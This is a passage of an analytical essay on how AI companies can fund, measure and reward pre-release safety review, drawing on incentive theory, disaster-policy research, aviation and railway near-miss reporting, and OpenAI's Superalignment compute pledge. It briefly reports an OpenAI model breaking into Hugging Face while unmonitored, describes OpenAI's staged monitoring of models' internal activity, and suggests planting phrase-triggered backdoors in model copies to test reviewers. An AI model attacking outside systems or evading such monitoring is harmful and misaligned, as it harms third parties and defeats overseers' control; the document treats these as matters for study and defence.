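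A manager might start out thinking that the review is equally likely to work this well or to do nothing. After ten safe releases, the manager should raise the probability that it works from 50% to only 53%. If at least one of the ten had caused an incident, the manager should have lowered it to 30%. So even if the manager reasons perfectly, reviewers gain little from a clean record and lose a lot from one failure.

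No company will have enough data to tell the two rates apart. A standard statistical test would need about 1,500 releases with review and 1,500 without. (This allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.) The expected number of incidents would be about 12 with review and 30 without. A company with 20 releases a year would need 150 years and would have to release half its models without review. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from one model to the next.

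Companies can also cut corners for a long time without visible harm. In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning ask why short-termism only occasionally leads to disaster. They again model capability as building up slowly, but their model has a tipping point. A company well above that point can take time from long-term investment to meet a quarterly target and recover afterwards. The same decision can start a self-reinforcing decline if the company is below it.

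This makes experience a poor guide. A manager who has rushed three reviews without harm may have learned only that the company had some slack, such as a few experienced testers who notice faults that the shortened test suite misses. Once those testers leave, a fourth rushed review is more dangerous than the first three, even on the same schedule.

### Paying for what managers can count

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmström and Milgrom studied how to pay people who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A strong reward for one task makes people work harder at it but can draw effort away from the others.

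A small version of their model shows how. An engineer puts effort *a* into new features and effort *b* into prevention. The company pays a bonus of *s* for each unit of feature work. It cannot measure prevention and pays nothing for it, but the engineer cares about it and gets satisfaction worth 1 per unit. Effort is tiring, and work on either task makes the other more tiring, so let the total cost be ½(*a*² + *b*² + *ab*). The engineer then chooses *a* and *b* to make the following as large as possible:

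*sa* + *b* − ½(*a*² + *b*² + *ab*)

For bonuses (*s*) between ½ and 2, the engineer puts *a* = (4*s* − 2)/3 units of effort into feature work and *b* = (4 − 2*s*)/3 into prevention. With a bonus of 1, each task gets two-thirds of a unit. Raising the bonus to 1.5 halves the effort on prevention. At a bonus of 2, prevention stops and feature work is three times what it was at a bonus of 1. The engineer looks productive to the manager and has stopped testing without being told to.

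Holmström and Milgrom reach a stronger result for workers who find all their tasks equally tiring and have no preference between them. Even a small bonus for the measured task leads these workers to put all their effort into it. If the other task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary with no bonus.

A company could try to restore the balance by paying for prevention too, perhaps with a bonus for every ten releases without a serious incident. At the rates in the earlier example, a very good review team would collect the bonus 92% of the time, and a team that did nothing would collect it 82% of the time. In the theory's basic one-task version, the best bonus rate, as a share of the value the worker creates, is 1/(1 + *rcv*), where *r* is how much the worker dislikes risk, *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes tiring, and *v* is how much the measure varies by chance.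 When the measure depends mostly on chance, as it does with rare incidents, the best rate is close to zero.

The theory also supports giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, which is an argument for a separate review team on steady salaries. But this moves the problem to the managers who set the team's budget and timetable if they still earn bonuses from launches.

Motives also matter. In the small model, an engineer who valued prevention at 2 instead of 1 would divide effort equally even with a bonus of 2. Hiring people who care about safety therefore helps, but a company that relies on this will need staff who care even more each time it raises the reward for shipping.

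### Voters and disaster spending

Governments also have to choose between preventing harm and responding to it, and their records make the choice easier to study. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether American voters reward presidents for disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lose their crops, and for preparedness, such as flood defences.

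They used data from almost all 3,141 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending per person over the previous three years. They allowed for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result. The estimates therefore depend on how spending and votes changed within a county, compared with the rest of the country.

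Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the incumbent party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra dollar prevented $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The statistical margin of error alone puts the first figure anywhere between about $1.60 and $13, and the next project may achieve less than the average past one. Even the low figure would justify the spending. Yet between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

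Whether spending won votes seemed to depend on who received the money. Only direct payments to individuals won votes, while shared forms of relief, such as clearing debris, won none. The data do not support the idea that voters forgot earlier spending. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Large projects did no better than small ones.

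This weakens the study as evidence that people prefer rescue to prevention. Voters may reward whoever sends them money, whatever it is for. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness payments too. The result is still discouraging for a release-review team, because its work benefits many people who will never know it. Executives who read the team's reports are better informed than most voters, so the effect is probably smaller inside a company.

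A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, which may explain part of the drop, but the drop is large. A safety team that wants more staff should probably ask soon after an incident.

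Information may have a more lasting effect. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed preparedness spending mainly because they didn't know about its advantages or misunderstood them, not because they lacked experience with disasters. Healy and Malhotra also looked at Project Impact, in which the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters with local residents and businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the governing Democrats' vote was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but the result at least suggests that people may reward prevention when they can see it.

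### Interviews inside technology companies

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in industry who worked on "responsible AI", a broad term that covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The interviewees most often described unclear accountability, incentives that discouraged this work, and poorly informed trade-offs between it and product performance. Decision-makers tended to act only under outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a product.

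OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly fits this description, because it tightened its controls after one of its models attacked Hugging Face. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits less well, because the company acted on its own test results before any customer used the model.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. The interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they lacked the authority and resources to get their recommendations adopted. Their companies gave priority to product launches, so an intervention that might delay one was unlikely to succeed. Managers worked towards numerical targets, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these staff relied on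 to get things done. Those who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially people from marginalised groups.

The economic models leave out the problem of reorganisation. A reviewer without formal authority depends on engineers who remember that the reviewer's last warning was right. If those engineers move to another team, the reviewer has to earn their successors' trust from scratch, and the company loses one of its few records of useful prevention.

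Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The sample could be biased in either direction, since people with a grievance may have been keener to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have signed the strictest agreements.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams, burnout, and timetables set by product groups that left time only for superficial tests. Some feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. The problem was worse at start-ups, which put survival first.

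The review also found progress since about 2023. More companies have created specialist roles and regular procedures, and some now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets, which has kept people doing this tedious work. The multitask model predicts that effect, and it also predicts the box-ticking, because a company that rewards documentation will get it whether or not anyone has thought hard about the contents.

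In some of the 161 studies, staff described persuading their leaders to invest in safety by appealing to regulation, customer demand, and long-term profit and reputation. Each appeal links the invisible benefit of preventing harm to something executives already track. According to several studies, the appeal to profit can backfire, because a company that values safety for its reputation may settle for looking safe.

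*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) covers the other side of the review, using interviews and a survey of product managers who worked with generative AI. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a manager had adopted a given practice were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high as where no supportive conditions existed. At the top of that range, a practice with a 20% chance of adoption would have a chance of about 52%. Company principles and policies were also associated with higher adoption of every practice in the survey. The paper does not list incentives, the fourth condition tested, among those with such a consistent link, so it gives little support to the idea that pay alone would solve the problem. The survey cannot show whether any of these conditions caused adoption, since committed leaders may hire managers who were already careful.

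This research shares some weaknesses. Of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. Interviewees often described the neglect of their own work, and few people in any department believe they have enough staff. Much of the research also concerns fairness and transparency in ordinary products. Teams that test frontier models for dangerous abilities may have more standing because their findings can affect whether a flagship model is released, but they also face greater commercial pressure for the same reason. The interviews are good evidence that staff across many companies face the same obstacles, but they cannot show how much harm the neglect has caused.

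### When scepticism is reasonable

Some preventive work deserves little credit. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that investing in better methods is risky, because people may misidentify the cause of a fault or buy tools that do not help. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the US government may have spent too much on airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because voters could easily see the measures. A year without incidents is also weak evidence that a precaution worked, since an ineffective safety team could have one too. When a team claims credit for such a year, it is sensible for executives to ask for better evidence.

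Whether a review is worth its cost also depends on the size of the possible harm. If review lowers the chance of an incident from 2% to 0.8%, it prevents one incident in about 83 releases. A review that costs $1 million therefore pays for itself only if an average incident would cost more than $83 million. An incident might not cost that much if the product is a chatbot that sometimes gives bad travel advice. But OpenAI's safety framework covers harms that run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and for those almost any reduction in risk would be enough. Cutting the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 100,000 would justify the same $1 million. However, nobody could observe so small a change, and the same reasoning would justify many useless precautions. The severity of a possible harm is a good reason to pay for review, but it isn't evidence that a particular review works.

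Testing a review team with 20 planted faults would show whether it is strong or weak far better than decades of incident records would. The company would secretly put serious faults into models or safeguards before review, and decide in advance that a good team should find at least nine. A team that catches 60% of such faults would pass about 94% of the time, and a team that catches 20% would pass about 1% of the time. The main weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the team would catch a new kind.

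Following up real findings also helps show whether a review is valuable. A valuable review finds faults that other people can reproduce, that the product team had missed, and that no later check would have caught. If findings never change a model, a safeguard or a decision, the review may have been wasted, or the reviewers may have lacked the authority to get good findings acted on. Before cutting a team because its findings changed nothing, an executive should check whether they were wrong or whether the company ignored them.

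## Measuring and rewarding preventive work

A manager can learn almost nothing about a review team from a year without incidents, so rewarding good reviewers requires looking at their work. Much of it can be judged from records of the faults they find, the forecasts they make, the time they take, and the problems that surface after they approve a model. Staff can raise their scores on any of these measures without reviewing better, often unintentionally, so it is safer to use several together and have someone outside the team do the scoring.

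### What a company can count

Confirmed faults are the easiest to credit. A fault should count once a second person has reproduced it, and someone outside the team should rate how much harm it could have done. Without that rating, a reviewer who finds a way to get the model's help with a pathogen earns no more credit than one who finds a rude answer. Reviewers can inflate the count by filing five wordings of the same jailbreak separately, so the company should count underlying causes instead of tickets. A falling total is hard to interpret, because the engineers may have built better safeguards or the testers may have stopped looking so hard.

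Forecasts give a record of a reviewer's judgement. Before a launch, each reviewer could state the probability that someone outside the company will publish a jailbreak of the biology filter within 90 days. When the 90 days are over, the company works out each reviewer's Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A reviewer who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of:

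(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The reviewer's answer affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to report the probability they believe. A reviewer who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse score of 0.30 for telling the product team the chance is zero.

Reviewers could still improve their scores by choosing questions with obvious answers, so someone else should set the questions and give every reviewer the same ones. A harder problem is that a forecast can change the outcome. If a reviewer predicts that a filter will fail and the company repairs it, the prediction looks wrong. The company can mostly avoid this problem by asking about tests it will run anyway, such as how many hours outside testers will need to break the filter in its current state.

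Some of a reviewer's best work is an argument, such as an explanation of why a good test score means less than it seems to. To assess this work, a senior colleague from another team can grade a random sample of reports. The grader shouldn't know how the releases turned out, because warning signs tend to look obvious after a failure. In a good report, the team separates what it tested from what it assumed and states what evidence would change its conclusion. Staff who learn the marking scheme may write longer reports containing all the expected phrases, but this helps them less if the grader also tries to reproduce one result from each report.

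Speed matters because a slow review is expensive and gives executives a reason to bypass it. But reviewers can pause the recorded review time by declaring a file incomplete, and product teams can start it early by submitting an incomplete file. The company should therefore time both teams, including how long product teams take to supply evidence and fix faults. It should never reward speed alone, because reviewers could then earn the reward by approving everything.

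When a problem appears after release, the company should ask whether reviewers could have caught it with the time and information they had. A panel from outside the team should decide this, because reviewers judging themselves will tend to conclude that nobody could have foreseen the problem. If reviewers lose money for every miss, they will have a reason to stop looking for more, so the company should give them credit for reporting their own.

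### Estimating how many faults the review missed

A company that secretly plants faults to test its reviewers can also use the results to estimate how many real faults they missed, a method software testers call error seeding. Suppose the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults, or 75%, and 30 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were 30 / 0.75 = 40 real faults, so they missed about 10.

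This assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find, which is unlikely if people plant only familiar kinds. The next table shows how the estimate changes if the team still finds 30 real faults but catches them at a different rate.

| Share of real faults the team catches | Real faults in total | Real faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
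| 25% | 120 | 90 |

If the planted faults are too easy to find, the company will greatly underestimate how many real faults it has missed. The estimate is also imprecise when few faults are planted. Finding 15 of 20, for example, is consistent with a true catch rate of about 53% to 89%, so the team may have missed anywhere from 4 to 26 real faults.

Sorting the faults by difficulty makes the estimate more reliable. For example, the team might have found all ten easy planted faults but only five of the ten hard ones. If 12 of the real faults it found were easy and 18 were hard, the estimate becomes 12 + 18 / 0.5 = 48 real faults, of which the team missed 18. Faults reported after release provide another check. If the company expected 10 missed faults and users report 25 in the next six months, the planted faults were too easy.

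Staff could plant a fault by training a copy of the model to help with a harmful task whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. They could also switch off one rule in a filter or put results from the wrong model into a Safeguards Report. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of every planted fault so that none reaches customers. The test should also include material without faults, because a team that objects to everything will catch every planted fault. The company should change the planters often, because reviewers may learn their habits, and keep them independent of the team's manager, who may ask for easy faults to get a flattering result.

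Two reviewers working separately can produce a similar estimate without planted faults. If one finds 24 faults, the other finds 20, and 16 are on both lists, then the second reviewer caught two-thirds of what the first one found. The second reviewer's 20 faults are therefore probably about two-thirds of the total, which puts the total at about 30. The pair found 28 of them and missed about two. But if both reviewers rely on the same test suite, they will tend to find and miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

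### Near misses and the aviation reporting system

An engineer may notice that a monitor was off for an afternoon, or that an agent tried a password it shouldn't have had, and fix the problem without telling anyone. Near misses like these are much more common than serious incidents, so a company can learn from them sooner. But people will report them only if it is safe to admit a mistake.

After a fatal crash in 1974, US aviation set up a system for sharing reports of near misses. On 1 December that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early while approaching Dulles airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines,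 according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA has run it since April 1976 because people are more willing to report to a body that cannot punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter for more information. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip of the form that names the reporter without keeping a copy, and later destroys the original report.

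The immunity is narrower than its reputation suggests. As FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out, the regulator can still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
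- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA cannot use the report itself for enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. In those cases, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Reports averaged about 400 a month at first and totaled 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 the total was over 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, and *ASRS Database Online* notes that the agency does not verify the reports, but people often act on the alerts. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway.

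The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic cut air travel. Reports can also fall because people have given up reporting. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation treated a decline in reports from its members as an encouraging sign but planned to check for "Reporting Fatigue". Its *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) more cautiously concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed. If an AI company sets a target for the number of reports, staff will file trivial ones to meet a higher target or withhold reports to meet a lower one.

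Staff can also abuse or misunderstand the immunity. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2009), the US transport department's auditor, investigated a related programme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which airlines and the FAA handle reports jointly. In January 2006, a mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots submitted the accident to the programme within 24 hours, and an FAA inspector later complained that it had been accepted. According to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, the audit found that some employees thought the programme was an amnesty, and that its guidelines on which incidents to exclude were unclear.

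### Whether reporting reduces accidents

NASA concedes that the number of accidents its Aviation Safety Reporting System has prevented is "unknowable". The best evidence from airlines is mixed. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007, found that airlines learned from accidents, including other companies' accidents, and from near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. This is a warning for AI companies, because when a filter fails with a harmless user, the danger is not obvious, and someone has to work out what would have happened with a malicious user.

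Railways offer a more direct test. In 2003, the US Federal Railroad Administration began work on a Confidential Close Call Reporting System modelled partly on ASRS. An outside body removes names from the reports, and a team of workers, managers and regulators looks for causes and recommends fixes. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed four pilot sites for five years each. Derailments fell by 20% to 41% at three sites, and injuries fell at one. Workers' views of the safety culture improved at all four. Ranney and colleagues concluded that detailed reports were more useful than numerous ones.

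These results are promising, but they come from only four sites, the railways were not chosen at random, and some of the decreases may have been due to chance. A later, broader evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found that participating railways sometimes had lower accident rates than others, but not consistently, and could not rule out other explanations. Only one railway formally tracked what happened after a report. Of the 232 fixes classified in the evaluation, about 44% were administrative changes and only 16% were engineering ones. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a newer pilot at a large freight railway, but its purpose was to improve how the pilot runs.

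Hospitals have had similar trouble turning reports into improvements. A 2015 review by Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?*, found little evidence that incident reporting detects hazards better than other methods, although it did help to improve some processes of care. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites a study in which only 15% of the incidents found in patients' charts were in the reporting system. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software and Shortcomings* cites another study, in which only 3% of processed reports included written advice on preventing a repeat.

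Reporting is probably worthwhile for an AI company, but mainly as a way to find things to fix. The company could send reports to someone outside the reporter's chain of management and waive discipline for honest mistakes reported within ten days. It should then credit teams for repairs that someone has checked. Anonymity will be harder to protect than in aviation. Multer and colleagues found that confidentiality was a weakness at smaller railways, and in a team of eight, the description of a fault may identify the person who reported it.

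### Paying people who check

Measuring preventive work well will not help much if reviewers earn more for approving releases. *Prudential Supervision*, part of the EU directive on banks, addresses this conflict for staff in control functions such as risk and compliance. These staff must have appropriate authority and be independent of the units they oversee. Banks must pay them for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well those units perform. A compliance officer's bonus can depend on the quality of her checks but not on the profits of the traders she supervises. The board must also periodically review the principles of the pay policy, and someone independent must check at least once a year that the bank is following it.

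The rule's effect is hard to isolate because it was introduced alongside many other reforms after the financial crisis. The case for it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, including Holmström and Milgrom's multitask theory. It would have less effect at an AI company than at a bank. A bank has many business units, so a compliance officer can earn a good bonus even in a year when the traders do badly. At a company that depends on one family of models, a bonus linked to company revenue is nearly the same as a bonus linked to the launch under review.

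METR's list of common elements of AI companies' safety policies does not include reviewer pay. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains nothing about bonuses or promotion for members of its Safety Advisory Group, or about authorship or bounties for safety staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework whether a group member earns more when a model ships.

### Equity as a conflict of interest

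AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which create a conflict of interest even if salaries and bonuses do not. A reviewer with $1 million in shares might expect a launch to raise the company's value by 10%, but also see a 1% chance of an incident that would halve that value. Approving the launch would gain her $100,000 and cost her about $5,500 in expected losses, leaving her nearly $95,000 better off on average.

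Shares give staff some reason to care about the company's long-term reputation, and the example accounts for that. But much of the harm from a serious incident would fall on people outside the company, and the share price would not fully reflect it. The conflict of interest is smaller when the choice is between launching now and a month later, since the reviewer keeps most of the gain either way. It is largest when the choice is whether to cancel a launch, which is also when reviewers most need to be independent.

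The cleanest remedy is to pay reviewers in cash or in a fund that holds many companies. But if the company grows quickly, equally skilled colleagues would become much richer than the reviewers, and the best reviewers might move to product teams. The company would have to offer enough cash to compete, and even then some candidates would prefer shares. If the company is private, reviewers may also already hold shares they cannot easily sell. A reasonable compromise is to give new reviewers cash instead of further shares and let reviewers who already hold shares sell first when the company arranges a sale. The company could also require everyone who votes on a release to declare their holdings to the board. People with very large holdings could still give advice but should not have the deciding vote.

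### Deferred pay and clawback

A company can also delay part of a bonus for several years, or take it back if something goes wrong (clawback). This seems well suited to harms that appear late, but the incentive is weak for rare harms. For example, a product executive might get a $1 million bonus for a launch and have to repay it after a serious incident. If skipping the review raises the chance of an incident from 0.8% to 2%, the executive's expected loss rises by $12,000, which many executives would accept to launch a month earlier.

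Clawback works much better when it depends on conduct. If the executive must repay the bonus for skipping a required test, and an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing, the expected cost rises to $500,000. The company can also act before a disaster happens. It must define the offences narrowly, for example as withholding a test result or launching without a required approval. Otherwise managers could use the threat of clawback to punish people they dislike.

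Clawback is a worse idea for reviewers, because a reviewer who loses pay whenever an approved model causes harm has a reason to approve nothing and to keep quiet about faults discovered after launch. Reviewers should lose deferred pay only for dishonesty or for ignoring their own procedures. They should not be penalized for an honest mistake if they report it, as under the FAA's waiver.

### The danger of paying for faults

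Paying reviewers for the faults they catch creates the opposite problem. If the company pays $1,000 per fault, a tester who could spend the week finding either twenty small faults or one dangerous one would earn $19,000 less by choosing the dangerous one. Paying more for severe faults reduces the distortion but leads to arguments about severity ratings. Reviewers might also hold back a finding until just before the launch, when it will look more dramatic, or keep testing after the useful work is done.

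This is a strong objection to paying a bonus for each fault, but not to measuring faults. Multitask theory suggests paying reviewers a steady salary. Managers can then use the full set of measures once or twice a year to decide raises and promotions. A reviewer who clears a sound model in three days, with good reasons, should get as much credit as one who finds a serious fault. If only objections earn credit, product teams will be right to suspect that reviewers object for their own benefit.

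### Promotion, authorship and bounties

Promotion probably matters more than bonuses, because it determines who stays and who has influence later. A company could let reviewers reach the same senior grades as product engineers without having to launch anything. A reviewer's case for promotion might include finding serious faults that others confirmed, creating a test that several teams now use, and approving a release for reasons that held up afterward. Senior technical staff from outside the product group should judge the case, since product managers may mainly remember the delays.

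Reviewers also need colleagues to know what they have prevented. Multer and colleagues found that railways rarely tracked repairs systematically, and so seldom told their workers about the reporting system's successes. After each serious fault is found, an AI company could send staff a short note explaining what the fault would have allowed, who found it and who fixed it. Engineers who repair faults quickly should share the credit, or they will have little reason to welcome the next report.

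Listing evaluators as authors on a system card gives them a reputation outside the company, which makes it easier for them to leave and therefore easier to disagree. Managers may add their names to work they did not do, so the card should state what each person contributed. Some staff who test models for dangerous weapons capabilities may prefer to stay anonymous, and the company should let them.

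Bounties suit people whose main job isn't review. A product engineer who stumbles on a flaw in another team's safeguard has little reason to spend a day documenting it, and a modest payment could change that. The company should exclude anyone who built the safeguard or already knew about the flaw. Otherwise an engineer could leave a flaw in place and tip off a friend to claim the bounty.

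## Setting the budget: money, computing power, staff and time

Paying reviewers well does little good if they lack the resources to do the work. A review needs money, computing power, staff and time, and a shortage of any one can spoil it even if the others are plentiful.

Of the four resources, money is the easiest to supply. A team of 40 reviewers, at a full cost of $1 million each a year, would cost $20 million over six months. That is about 0.12% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Money is more likely to run short for unplanned expenses, such as a laboratory study or a contract with outside testers three weeks before a launch. A reserve that the head of review can spend without approval covers most of these.

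Computing power is harder to find, because companies must book much of it years ahead and every chip a reviewer uses is unavailable for training or for customers. Reviewers may also need a great deal. By mid-August 2026, as OpenAI (2026) reported in an account of its researchers' use of coding agents, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference (the running of a trained model) a day, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, the 40 reviewers would use $6 million at the lower rate and $70 million at the higher one. Testers who set agents to attack a new model day and night probably resemble the heavy users, so their computing power could cost more than their salaries. (These are the prices outside developers pay. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.)

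Review teams run short of staff because product teams want the same people and a new evaluator needs months to learn the company's systems. They run short of time because review comes last, so if training finishes ten days late and the launch date doesn't move, reviewers have ten fewer days to work.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources on 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It announced a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Over the next four years, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem.

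The promise was smaller than it sounds because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and the total was growing very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI companies, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600 chips. If OpenAI had kept them all on alignment, they would have made up 5.3% of its computing power in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025. These percentages are rough, since the promise applied to computing power OpenAI had "secured", which might have included chips on order.

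Even so, the team's share of the company's ordinary computing budget was far below 20%, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Executives reassessed that budget every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

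Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, and that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the work would continue within the company's wider research. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each model. They described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theory about future ones.

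Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. Five said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the staff forced Altman's return, but another said that the team had been short of chips from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It had originally pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to the team, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have argued that work elsewhere counted towards the 20%. It published no figures that would show whether it had kept the pledge.

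A similar pledge can avoid most of these problems by naming the period, the work that counts, the person who reports the result and the total from which the company calculates the share. The refused flex requests matter as much as the percentage, because they were an early sign of failure that management did not have to show anyone else. A company could send its board a list of every refusal, with the reason. A budget that depends on one person's standing can also disappear when that person leaves. According to Kahn's sources, when the team lost Sutskever, it lost its only member with enough political standing to win arguments over chips.

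### What developers disclose about safety compute

Two developers have since published figures for the resources their safety work uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot with the work. The system runs in stages to save computing power. Lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power to examine what the model did and why.

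This 20% is the extra computing power needed to monitor a given amount of work, and it is unrelated to the 20% of 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing power goes to the monitored work. If that share were 30%, monitoring would add 6% to the company's use of computing power. OpenAI told The Register that the cost came from internal research and that it would not pass it on to customers.

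OpenAI used to monitor mainly the work it considered most dangerous, rather than all training and inference that used tools. This saved money but relied on staff knowing in advance which work was dangerous. Constantin reported that monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. A company that monitors selectively should therefore spend a small part of its budget on monitoring random samples of the work it believes to be safe.

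Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. The company reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* dates to 13–20 July 2026. Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted work advancing safety and capability equally as capability work, so the true share may be higher. The sample week may also have been unusual, particularly since the company was investigating its own security incidents that month. The figure covers only research, not the chips that serve customers, and much safety research has nothing to do with reviewing a particular release.

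Still, outsiders can ask for the same figure next year and see whether it has changed, which they could never do for the Superalignment team.

### Counting and moving staff

Developers do not publish comparable numbers of safety staff. After several declined to give any figures, a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported that the firm had found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

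Glass.ai used a generous definition that included security, alignment with human values and protection of users' mental health, and it even counted fellows on temporary contracts and bug-bounty participants. But a search of public profiles will miss staff who describe their jobs vaguely or not at all. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the numbers too low without supplying their own, and Anthropic argued that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This is a fair point about an engineer who spends half the week on filters, but it makes the claim of an undercount impossible to check. Most of the 373 people counted probably do not review releases, so the number who could tell a chief executive that a model is not ready is likely much smaller.

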